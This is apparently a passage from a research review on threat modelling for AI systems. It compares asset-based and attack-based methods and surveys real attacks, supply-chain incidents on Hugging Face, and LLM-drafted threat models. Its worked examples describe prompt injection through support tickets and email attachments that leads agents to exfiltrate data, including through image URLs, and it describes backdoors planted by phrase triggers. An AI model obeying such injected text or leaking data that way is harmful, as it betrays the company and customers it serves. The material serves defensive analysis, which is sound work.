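Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that evasion attacks need with the number that companies allow. Eight of the eleven attacks that worked without access to the model needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8 per cent of practitioners reported a limit in that range. That percentage understates the attacks' practical relevance, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works where the limit is 100,000 or where there is no limit. Grosse and colleagues note in their discussion of model stealing that 28.8 per cent of the practitioners' models allowed at least 100 queries.

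### What real attackers do

Critics can accept this reasoning and still doubt that it is useful. If weak access is enough to put an attack in scope, the defender may end up listing most of the attacks in the academic literature, while real attackers do something much simpler.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks described elsewhere as "real-world", mostly from MITRE's ATLAS. It argues that academics carried out some of them without malicious intent, so it is unclear who would want to carry them out maliciously. It also argues that other attacks would not have achieved anything a real attacker was likely to want.

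*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents three case studies made with the help of large companies. One of them, summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that typically try to steal passwords. The detector passes pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial ones, about 2 per cent. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. Because the sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, it does not show how many adversarial pages fooled the detector completely.

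Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks on ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check claims for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. According to federal prosecutors, a man used wigs in a later $2.5 million fraud scheme.

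Little had changed by May 2026, at least for network intrusion detection software. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. Attackers cannot read the model's parameters, outsiders normally cannot query it, and the measurements it uses constrain one another. The paper describes blind changes to network traffic as the most practical attack because they require no queries or knowledge of the model. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, since a defender may never notice a successful evasion.

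These findings are a good reason not to copy requirements from academic papers, but they support using minimum capabilities. Cropping a logo is a limited change to an input, so the phishing pages meet the minimum requirement for evasion. A defender who believed evasion requires gradients would have ruled it out for any detector with secret parameters, and would not have expected these 100 pages. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1 per cent of systems gave third parties the access needed for evasion with full knowledge of the model, while 34.6 per cent gave them the access needed for evasion without it. A defender who assumed that evasion requires full knowledge would have missed nearly nine in ten of the systems where it was possible.

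Computing gradients is a technique, and the same attack can often succeed without it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the best result, instead of calculating which bytes to change. The paper's assumption about attackers is plausible but not based on observed attacks.

The survey also casts doubt on the idea that nearly everything is in scope.

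| Attack | Share of practitioners' systems that gave third parties the necessary access |
|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | 4.1% |
| Backdoor through training data | 4.7% |
| Evasion without access to the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | 37.3% |

Each of these attacks was out of scope for most systems, and a quarter of the practitioners gave third parties no access to anything. The true access figures for many products are probably higher now, because the survey dates from 2023, before companies widely used agents that read text from strangers, and the table leaves out employees and people who can contribute through public data.

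The critics are right that the defender still has to rank the attacks in scope, for example by what they would cost an attacker. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) measures a detector's security by the cheapest set of changes that gets a phishing page past it. Giving attackers more options can lower this cost but cannot raise it. When many pages could get through with one cheap change, several types of model were equally easy to evade. Switching to a more accurate model would then do little good, and the defender would have to judge pages by features that are expensive to fake.

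### Testing a defence

Someone looking for attacks should assume the weakest access that is enough, because they want to know whether any adversary could succeed, while someone testing a defence should assume the strongest, because they want to know whether every adversary would fail. Both rules assume that extra access never spoils an attack. On that assumption, an attack that fails for an adversary who can read the parameters and knows how the defence works also fails for everyone with less access. An attack that fails for a customer limited to 100 queries might still succeed for one who can make 10,000.

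Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers have often published defences tested against adversaries who were too weak, and that stronger attacks then broke them. They cite one study in which attacks got past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another in which attacks adapted to each defence defeated 13 of them. They recommend testing every new defence with attacks designed to beat it.

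A tester needs the freedom to choose the best technique as well as the access to use it. Some defences hide a model's gradients, so a standard gradient-based attack fails even with full access to the parameters. An adversary who sees only the model's verdicts might still succeed by trial and error. Extra access does not make an adversary weaker, because one with full access can use trial and error too. They can also estimate the hidden gradients, a method that defeated several of these defences.

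A defence that fails this test may still be worth having. If it stops phishing pages with cropped and blurred logos, it will hinder the attackers Apruzzese and colleagues found. But the defender should keep evasion in scope, because an adversary with better access or more patience could still get past it.

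## From one system to its list of attacks in scope

To list the attacks in scope for a product, a team needs two documents. The adversary footprint describes the product. The second document is a store of attack requirements, which describes attacks without reference to any product. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues set out the work in five steps:

1. Go through the product stage by stage and record what adversaries could do to each asset.
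2. Add an assumption about each component that came from outside.
3. Break known attacks down into their minimum requirements and store them.
4. Compare the stored requirements with the footprint.
5. Choose mitigations for the attacks in scope.

The first three steps can happen in any order. In step 1, the team takes one stage, such as data collection, and lists the assets present. It then goes through the vulnerabilities found in its ordinary security review and writes down what each would let an adversary do, including any limits. If the answer depends on the adversary, the team writes separate entries for a remote attacker and an employee. It does the same for training and deployment.

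Some dangers are obvious without a store of attacks. For example, a flaw that lets an intruder read the stored dataset permits theft. Other dangers appear only in step 4, when an entry from one stage combines with an entry from another.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give no procedure for step 5, but they point out that a defence need not be in the same component as the weakness. Suppose a carmaker learns that someone could have planted a backdoor in the model that interprets its cars' camera images. Retraining would be expensive, but the carmaker could instead check the model's output against a lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser light. The backdoor would remain, but fooling the camera model would no longer be enough to control the car.

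### Assumptions about downloaded components

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept three grounds for trusting a downloaded model: records of its history, its producer's reputation, and facts about the model itself, such as wide use and outside study. With none of these, the company would have to assume that an adversary had fully controlled the model's production.

Download counts and likes are easy to fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page that posed as OpenAI's page for one of its models. It copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and told visitors to run a program that stole passwords. In under 18 hours it became the top trending page on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these figures, since 657 of the 667 accounts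 that liked the page had names that fitted one of two auto-generated patterns.

An attacker can also take over a trusted model's name. Hugging Face identifies each model by the author's name and the model's name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that when an author deletes an account, someone else can register the same author name and upload a different model at the old address. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team that reported the problem, concluded that a name alone is not enough reason to trust a model. A company should therefore record the exact version it downloaded and the file's hash.

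The platform itself can be attacked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported in July that an intruder had broken into part of the company's production systems. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and its checks on its published software packages found nothing wrong. Anyone who had justified an assumption by citing the platform's security needed to review that assumption, and could then cite the disclosure, with its date, as new evidence.

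Outside evaluations of a model are more informative about some attacks than others. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026. It found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. A company could use this result to estimate how often prompt injection would succeed, but not to rule out a backdoor, because testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to type it.

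Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, recommend that companies verify a model file's checksum or signature, scan it for malicious code and backdoors, and run the model in an isolated environment first. They also recommend using reputable platforms, although they report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and others a year later that exploited the same weakness.

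Marshall and colleagues assumed compromise from the start, and many of their review questions concern what the company would do next, such as how it would notice that its data was poisoned, whether it could trace a bad record to the point where it entered the dataset, and whether it could return to an earlier model and retrain. Microsoft still takes this general approach. Its *Complete AI threat modeling* refers readers to the 2019 guidance for advice on treating outside inputs as untrusted, and Microsoft elsewhere advises teams to treat every boundary where external data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

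A company is better off starting with the harsher assumption, because it will miss fewer attacks and can relax the assumption for a careful publisher as it gathers evidence. Either way, it should answer the questions about detection and recovery, since none of the evidence described here rules out a backdoor that the publisher planted.

### The matching rule

In plain words, the rule that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues publish for step 4 is:

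```
for each attack in the store:
    for each requirement of the attack:
        search the footprint for a capability that satisfies it
    if every requirement has a match:
        mark the attack in scope
        list the weaknesses that supply the capabilities
    otherwise:
        mark the attack out of scope
        write down which requirements have no match
```

A capability satisfies a requirement if it is the required capability over the same asset, or a stronger one that implies it. The last line matters when the system changes. If the team knows that an attack is out of scope only because outsiders cannot see a certain output, it knows to recheck that attack if the output changes.

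Because the store and the footprint are separate, a change to one usually leaves the other intact.

| What changes | What the team has to do | What it can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish a new attack | Add its requirements to the store and compare them with the footprint | The footprint |
| The product gains a feature or loses a weakness | Correct the affected entries and compare again | The store |
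| The company builds a second product with the same downloaded model | Map the new product's footprint | The store, and the assumptions about the model |
| News arrives about a supplier | Revise the assumption in every product that relies on it | The store, and the rest of each footprint |

Two products can share an assumption about how a supplier made a model, because it doesn't depend on how either product uses the model. The consequences can still differ, since a backdoor that makes a model give bad advice does more harm in a medical product than in a game. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add that the team must check that the original reasons for the assumption still hold, which takes less work than repeating the analysis.

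### A support assistant, as an illustration

This example uses an invented company that sells accounting software to other firms. Its support staff use an AI assistant that runs on the company's own servers. The assistant uses an open-weight model that the company downloaded and fine-tunes every month on closed support tickets. When a staff member asks about a ticket, the software builds a prompt from the question, the ticket's text and relevant passages from internal documents. The assistant can also send email. Only client firms can open tickets.

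The team considers three adversaries: a customer, a support employee who uses the assistant every day, and an engineer on the training team. The engineer is an insider with more access, who can alter the stored tickets and the model but cannot open tickets or see live conversations. The footprint below omits any weaker capability that a listed one implies.

| Asset | Customer | Support employee | Training engineer |
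|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets in the training data | Contribute | Contribute; partially inspect | Make arbitrary changes |
| Fine-tuned weights | Influence | Influence | Make arbitrary changes |
| Internal documents | None | Partially inspect | None |
| The adversary's own questions | None | Make arbitrary changes | Make arbitrary changes, on a test copy |
| Answers to those questions | None | Inspect | Inspect, on a test copy |
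| Another staff member's prompt | Contribute, through a ticket | Contribute, through notes on a ticket | None |
| Emails the assistant sends | Partially inspect, if addressed to them | Partially inspect, if addressed to them | Partially inspect, if addressed to them |
| Size and timing of other people's encrypted traffic | None | None | None |

The downloaded model needs its own entry. The company took a pinned version from the publisher's account, and the file's hash matched the published one, so the team assumes nobody altered the file after publication. The publisher discloses little about the model's training data, so the team assumes anyone who can publish a web page could have contributed to it.

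Next, the team compares the footprint with six attacks from the store, first for each adversary alone and then for all three together.

| Attack | Minimum requirements | Customer | Employee | Engineer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Backdoor through tickets | Contribute to the training tickets; contribute to a staff member's prompt | In | In | Out | In |
| 2. Prompt injection to steal documents | Contribute to a staff member's prompt; partially inspect the emails | In | In | Out | In |
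| 3. Extraction of training tickets | Write one's own questions; inspect the answers | Out | In | In | In |
| 4. Theft of the fine-tuned weights | Inspect the weights | Out | Out | In | In |
| 5. Backdoor through edited weights | Inspect the weights and make limited changes to them; contribute to a staff member's prompt | Out | Out | Out | In |
| 6. Inferring topics from encrypted traffic | Observe the size and timing of the traffic | Out | Out | Out | Out |

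In the first attack, a customer opens tickets whose text teaches the model to recommend a refund whenever a certain odd phrase appears. The company trains on them. Later the customer puts the phrase in a new ticket, and the assistant tells a staff member to pay. The engineer could plant the same backdoor with far less trouble but has no way to put the phrase in front of the staff. (An engineer who chose a phrase that ordinary tickets contain would not need one. That attack has a separate entry, with no requirement over the prompt.)

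The assumption about the downloaded model adds a second route to this backdoor. A customer who can publish web pages could have poisoned the publisher's training data instead of the tickets. This route looks much harder, because the customer would have needed to get enough pages past the publisher's filters, but the customer has the access to attempt it.

In the second attack, the customer writes a ticket telling the assistant to find the company's internal price list and email it to the customer. The customer can do this without an account on the assistant. CAISI calls this kind of attack agent hijacking and gives stealing a user's sensitive data as one example of its aims.

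The engineer can already read the tickets, so the third attack would gain them nothing. An employee would gain more from it, because the model was trained on tickets from every team and the employee can read only some of them.

The fifth row shows the effect of pooling all the adversaries' capabilities, as the published rule does. The rule would put this attack in scope without showing that the engineer and a customer would have to work together. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes more generally that abilities such as writing prompts, altering logs and tampering with datasets may belong to different classes of adversary. The separate columns preserve that distinction, so the team could deal with the first two attacks before the fifth while keeping the fifth in scope.

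The fifth row also depends on what the team assumes about the publisher. Under Marshall and colleagues' assumption, someone at the publisher could already have edited the weights. If that person's firm also bought the accounting software, one adversary would meet both requirements.

The sixth attack is out of scope only for these three people. If support staff started working from cafés, someone on the same Wi-Fi network could observe the traffic, and the table would need a fourth column for that person.

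#### A second pass

The published rule compares each attack with the footprint once, but a successful attack can give an adversary new capabilities. A customer who succeeds with the second attack can get the assistant to follow an instruction and send back the result, which is nearly as good as querying it directly. The customer could tell it to recite old tickets from other firms. Extraction is then in scope for the customer too, although the table lists it as out of scope.

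Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues record the effect of each attack beside its requirements, so the team has the information for a second pass. It would add those effects to the footprint, repeat the comparison and stop when a pass adds no new attacks. It should mark the attacks added this way as conditional, since they depend on an earlier attack having worked.

The rule also leaves out quantities. If a customer can open only 20 tickets a month, someone has to check by hand whether that is enough for the attack.

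### When the requirement is too strong

Now suppose that the analyst who filled the store wrote "make limited changes" wherever "contribute" would have been enough.

| Adversary | Attacks in scope with correct requirements | Attacks in scope with inflated requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 1, 2 | None |
| Employee | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Engineer | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| All three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |

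The company would conclude that its customers could not attack the assistant, and would focus on watching its own staff. Combining the adversaries does not help, because nobody in the footprint can edit another staff member's prompt.

The backdoor entry that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues publish contains a milder version of this mistake, because it requires the ability to "make limited changes" to the inputs. That suits their image filter, but a customer of the support desk can only contribute a ticket to a prompt. If the team copied the published entry unchanged, the first and fifth attacks would be out of scope for everybody, even though a phrase in a ticket can serve as the trigger. The store therefore depends on the product more than its designers suggest, and a team should recheck entries when it moves from images to text.

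### One changed control and one new attack

Microsoft recommends allow lists for external calls, which let software contact only approved destinations. Suppose the company applies one to email, so that the assistant can write only to company addresses and staff email customers themselves. This changes one cell of the footprint, because customers can no longer see any of the assistant's emails. Only the second attack involves those emails, so the team rechecks only that row. The attack is now out of scope for customers but still in scope for employees. The conditional entry for extraction by a customer also disappears.

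The first attack remains, because a customer who wants a refund does not need to read the assistant's emails. An injection that makes the assistant send a colleague false instructions would also remain in scope. If staff paste the assistant's text into their own replies, the customer's entry would be "partially inspect, after a staff member has read it". Data theft would then still be in scope, but it would work only if the staff member failed to notice the data in the text. The team also has to check for other ways data could leave the system, such as images that the answer window loads from the web, which researchers have used to take data from Microsoft's Copilot.

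The break-in at Hugging Face can serve as the new attack. The intruder supplied a malicious dataset, and the company's processing software ran code from it through both a loader that accepts code and a flaw in how the software handled a configuration file. From the machine where the code ran, the intruder collected credentials and reached several internal clusters.

The attack requires that the adversary can supply a file to the data-processing software and that the software runs instructions in the file. Customers of the invented company may meet the first requirement, since they can add tickets to the training data. The footprint contains nothing about the second, because the team listed the tickets as an asset but not the machine that processes them, so somebody has to check the software. They find that it extracts plain text and discards attachments, so the attack is out of scope for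 customers. The engineer could supply such a file but can already run programs on that machine.

The team can reuse a footprint unchanged only when a new attack uses assets already in it. This attack did not, so the team had to examine one program, which is still much less work than searching the whole product again. The team can reuse the new entry for the processing machine when it assesses the next attack of this kind.

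### Enterprise RAG and the Rust agent

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues test their method on two systems they chose themselves, and for both they drop much of the vocabulary they had just defined.

Enterprise RAG is an open-source design for assistants that answer questions from a company's documents, emails and databases. Guard software checks the text before the system assembles the prompt and again after the model answers. The case summary lists capabilities mostly as "read", "write" and "execute", and uses "contribute" once, for fake data added during processing.

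For the company's data, which includes its email, the summary gives "write (data poisoning)" as the threat and access controls, data validation and integrity checks as the defences. A stranger can add to this data without write access by sending the company an email, and access controls on the stored mail will not stop new mail from arriving. If the case had used "contribute" instead of "write", this gap would have been easy to see. "Execute (jailbreaking)" is a different kind of error, because it names an attack rather than a degree of access.

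Two of the requirements for a jailbreak, bypassing the guard and receiving unfiltered output, are circular because they describe a jailbreak that has already worked. To match them, the team would have to put "can bypass the guard" in the footprint, which it could know only by finding the attack some other way.

Any employee with an account can write a query and read the answer, so a jailbreak is in scope. The strength of the guard affects only how likely a jailbreak is. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude that clever prompts might get past the guard and that the company should concentrate its defences there. They may well be right, but they didn't need a footprint to reach that conclusion.

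The second case, the agent that writes and builds Rust programs, is more specific but has a more serious problem. The attacker wants the project to download a malicious public package in place of an internal one with the same name. The listed requirements include write access to the project's list of packages, but the attacker in the example never has this access. They write a prompt, and the agent edits the list. The prompt gives the attacker at most influence over the list, which does not meet the requirement. The published rule would therefore put this attack out of scope unless the analyst counts the agent's permissions as the attacker's own.

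Such an attack needs little access. Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's public registry. PyTorch, a popular AI library, kept a legitimate package of that name in its own index, but Python's installer preferred the public version. Users therefore installed the malicious package themselves, without the attackers having to edit anyone's project, and it sent their usernames and files to the attackers.

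To attack the Rust agent, an adversary probably needs at least to know the name of an internal package and be able to publish under that name in the public registry. The attack then works if the project's dependency list names the package without specifying its source. The attacker can try to cause this omission with a prompt, but the agent might also leave the source out by mistake. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention the registry in their description of the technique but not in its requirements, so a company using their entry would check who can edit its files, even though the attacker only needs to upload a package to the public registry. One of their proposed mitigations, a build command that always uses the private registry, would still protect the project no matter who wrote the faulty line.

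They extend the case with a second attack, in which someone uses the agent's debugger to read encryption keys from memory. They name five assets and explain the part each plays, but do not give the capability the attacker needs over any of them. Without those capabilities, another team could learn from the description but could not compare it with a footprint.

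## How asset-based analysis has performed beside other methods

A threat model can go wrong by leaving out a real threat or by listing one that does not apply. Researchers measure these errors with two fractions:

recall = real threats found / all real threats

precision = real threats found / all threats reported

Neither precision nor recall means much alone, because an analyst who reports every threat imaginable has perfect recall but poor precision. Many studies also measure productivity, the number of correct threats found in a given time.

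Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give neither figure for their method. They built an engine that automatically compares stored attacks with a footprint, but report no measurements of it. The closest thing to a test of asset-based threat modelling for AI used a different tool, ThreatFinderAI.

### Seven users and a healthcare platform

Von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI on the design of a real platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts first modelled the platform without the tool: two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They found 44 threats using industry reports and research papers. ThreatFinderAI's store held 96 threats, including all 44.

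Seven people who reported no knowledge of security then watched a video tutorial and used the tool to model the same platform. The experts judged that four of them had found all the relevant threats. These four were two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist who knew little about AI. The seven participants also rated the tool on a standard usability questionnaire, giving it scores from 45 to 85 out of 100, with an average of 62.

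This evidence is encouraging but weak. Even if the seven had been a random sample, four successes would be consistent with a true success rate from 18 to 90 per cent. No comparison group used another method or worked without the tool. The experts who wrote the reference list also marked the answers, and von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the list is complete.

The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. A user who accepted all 96 threats in the store would have perfect recall against the experts' list, but a precision of only 46 per cent. In practice the tool suggests only threats that match the assets in the user's diagram, and some of the 52 threats not on the experts' list may be real ones that the experts missed. Users still had to discard less relevant suggestions, and the study does not report how many each user kept.

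Filters can shorten the list, but they can also hide important threats. In a second study, a law firm considered using a language model to draft objection letters. ThreatFinderAI found ten assets in the diagram but displayed only four because the firm had chosen confidentiality as its goal. The team set aside one of the four, the case files, because they came from an outside service. It focused on customer information and ended with three threats, all leaks, and prompt injection was not among them. If the case files enter the prompt, someone who can add text to a file might be able to make the model disclose customer data. A record of who can contribute to each part of the input would have revealed that possibility.

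### Adding likelihood to assets

MATRA, Van hamme and colleagues' method, also estimates likelihood, which a finding of scope does not include. Once the owners have rated the harm, the analyst draws an attack tree for each harmful outcome. The tree lists the objectives the adversary must achieve below the outcome, and the possible ways to achieve each objective in this system below that objective.

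For each of these ways, the analyst makes two ratings on a scale of low, moderate and high: how well the adversary's skill matches what the attack needs, and how likely it is to succeed against the existing defences. A lookup table combines the two into one likelihood. An adversary will presumably choose the easiest way to achieve each objective, but has to achieve all the objectives, so the hardest one sets the limit:

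likelihood of an objective = highest likelihood among the ways to achieve it

likelihood of the outcome = lowest likelihood among the objectives

risk = likelihood × impact

Low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, so the maximum risk is 9.

In the OpenClaw case study, a malicious customer sends a support email with an attachment containing hidden instructions, meant to make the agent look up other customers' records and send them out. The attack takes two objectives, and its impact is high.

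| Defences | Making the agent follow the instructions | Getting the data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox with no network access | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, outbound allow-list and output cleaning | High | Low | 3 |

The sandbox, a closed-off environment for running commands, stopped the agent from sending data with a typed command. But the agent's email tool ran outside the sandbox, and the agent could also put stolen data in the web address of an image, which the messaging app Telegram would load automatically. Because these routes stayed open, the sandbox left the score unchanged. The risk fell only when an allow-list restricted email recipients and a filter removed or rewrote web addresses containing encoded data.

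An adversary footprint would have led to the same conclusion about the sandbox, because the customer could still see part of the agent's output. It would be less informative about the other two controls. The attack would be out of scope only if they closed every exit, and even one unlikely exit would leave it in scope, as it was with no defences. MATRA's scores show the improvement between those two extremes.

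MATRA also covers accidents. In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent forgets the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. A list of what adversaries could do would not include this, because there is no adversary. Van hamme and colleagues rate the risk at 6, falling to 3 if the agent can only read the database. (That would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer asked.)

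The scores come from expert judgement, and a single rating can change the result. Under MATRA's tables, the same three defences would leave a risk of 6 instead of 3 if the analyst judged that extracting the data took little skill.

MATRA's rule for combining likelihoods is also crude. An adversary who tried three independent ways to achieve an objective, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time, but MATRA counts only the best one. The rule overstates the likelihood instead when an attack must achieve two independent objectives with a 50 per cent chance each. Both would succeed only 25 per cent of the time, but the rule rates the pair as highly as either one alone. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk from several moderate paths, and advise looking at the full set of paths as well as the easiest.

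### Failure analysis and catalogues of attacks

STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani's method, uses failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from military and aerospace engineering. The analyst lists what each asset is supposed to do and which other assets it relies on, then asks how it could fail. The analyst then matches the failures to STRIDE threats.

Mauri and Damiani apply asset-based analysis to a solar energy company that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings. The training data needs integrity and authenticity, so the relevant threats are tampering and spoofing. An adversary could tamper with the data by adding false readings or by changing the labels on real ones. Devices at the power station sign each reading, which lets the analyst rule out false readings. But the company's software adds the labels later, so the signatures do not protect the labels.

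The signatures prevent an outsider from contributing readings but do not prevent limited changes to the labels. An analysis based on capabilities treats these as two separate capabilities, whereas STRIDE calls both "tampering", and Mauri and Damiani needed a separate tree diagram to distinguish them. But their questions about failure reveal problems that an analyst looking for adversaries would miss, such as training data that does not represent the conditions in which the model will run.

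The only evidence for STRIDE-AI is this one case, which included no test with users. Von der Assen and colleagues also criticise it for relying on manual work. Mauri and Damiani ranked the threats with DREAD, a scoring system they describe as too subjective to use on its own.

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, prefer to start from attacks, as MITRE's ATLAS does, and propose their own taxonomy of attacks on data, models and inputs. They argue that this approach applies published research more directly, and that an asset-based method may suit developers better than it suits organisations that only use AI software.

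Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because customers cannot see inside their suppliers' systems. A customer can read a list of attacks without knowing how the supplier's system works, but may be unable to decide which of them apply. Kumar and colleagues tested their method on two real products and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested theirs on two other systems, so the results cannot settle the disagreement. In practice, analysts seldom use one approach alone. MATRA and ThreatFinderAI, for example, both take threats from ATLAS.

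### Experiments on ordinary software

Researchers have run more controlled experiments on conventional software, but many compare two versions of STRIDE. In STRIDE-per-element, analysts examine each part of a data flow diagram, such as a database or a user, separately. In STRIDE-per-interaction, they examine each exchange between parts.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) cites a controlled experiment that found no statistically significant difference between two STRIDE variants in precision, recall or productivity. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated the comparison but did not measure recall, because the researchers did not identify the threats that participants had missed. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the teams that examined interactions did better in the replication, but again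 the difference was not significant.

These results do not prove that the two versions are equally good, because small experiments can easily miss a real difference. They can also find differences that later disappear. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes a replication that found two methods statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and controls they produced, which the original study had not. A single favourable experiment on an asset-based method would therefore need repeating.

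None of these comparisons shows whether analysts find more by starting from assets, from attacks or from a diagram. To find out, researchers could give similar teams the same AI system with known weaknesses, assign each team a method, and count the weaknesses found, the false alarms and the hours spent. A one-afternoon test would understate the benefit of the method of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, which should save most of its time when later attacks appear.

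### Language models that draft threat models

Research on computer chips provides stronger evidence for keeping a store of known threats. *ATLAS* (Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name, unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. The tool gives GPT-5 a chip's design code, definitions of seven kinds of asset, and a database with a threat model for each known type of hardware weakness. GPT-5 identifies the chip's assets, matches them to weaknesses in the database, and writes a rule that the chip should obey. Separate software then tries to prove that the design obeys the rule or finds a case where it does not.

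Tashdid and colleagues tested the tool on 48 bugs in chip designs from three security competitions. It identified the right weakness for 39 of them, or 81 per cent, and wrote a correct rule for 33. Without the database, GPT-5 identified only 13, or 27 per cent. Five of the bugs had no reference answer, and the researchers assumed the tool was right about those. Leaving them out gives 34 of 43, or 79 per cent, so the assumption makes little difference.

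The experiment shows the value of the database more clearly than the value of starting from assets, because the researchers did not test the database with a different starting point. It also provides better evidence about recall than about precision. The tool usually named three possible weaknesses for each bug, and the researchers counted the extra ones as relevant rather than as false alarms, even though an engineer would still have to investigate them.

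In *THREATFOREST*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that divides work among several AI agents to read an application's source code and produce threats, attack trees and mitigations. It also matches each attack step to a technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. They compared the tool on seven applications with a single agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and produced everything in one output.

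| Measure | ThreatForest | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of threat descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of steps matched to a defensible technique | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of mitigations (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Average attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Average cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest produced far more material than the single agent, but much of the extra was wrong. At these rates, about 70 of ThreatForest's 240 steps would have a defensible match, compared with about 55 of the single agent's 87. A reviewer using ThreatForest would get about 15 more good matches and about 140 more bad ones. Leo and colleagues trace the problem to a small language model that picks the technique whose description most resembles the step. The single agent did better by naming the technique itself.

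These scores do not measure recall, because the researchers had no list of the real threats in each application. ThreatForest reported exactly 12 threats for every application, from a chatbot to a car factory, which suggests that the number depended more on the tool than on the application. The raters were language models from the same family as the model under test. A rater from another family gave similar but slightly higher scores on a small sample.

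*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting threats into the six STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not always, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. Models adapted to security or telecommunications did not consistently outperform general ones.

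Language models can produce plausible threats with so little effort that checking them may take more of an analyst's time than thinking of them. Wäspi (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, added a language model to ThreatFinderAI and split the task into two steps, one that proposes threats from a diagram and one that checks them. This let him evaluate each step separately through interviews. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* describes a planned experiment on whether a diagram or a language model's advice helps people tell real threats from false ones. None of the earlier experiments it reviews had studied how to support that judgement.
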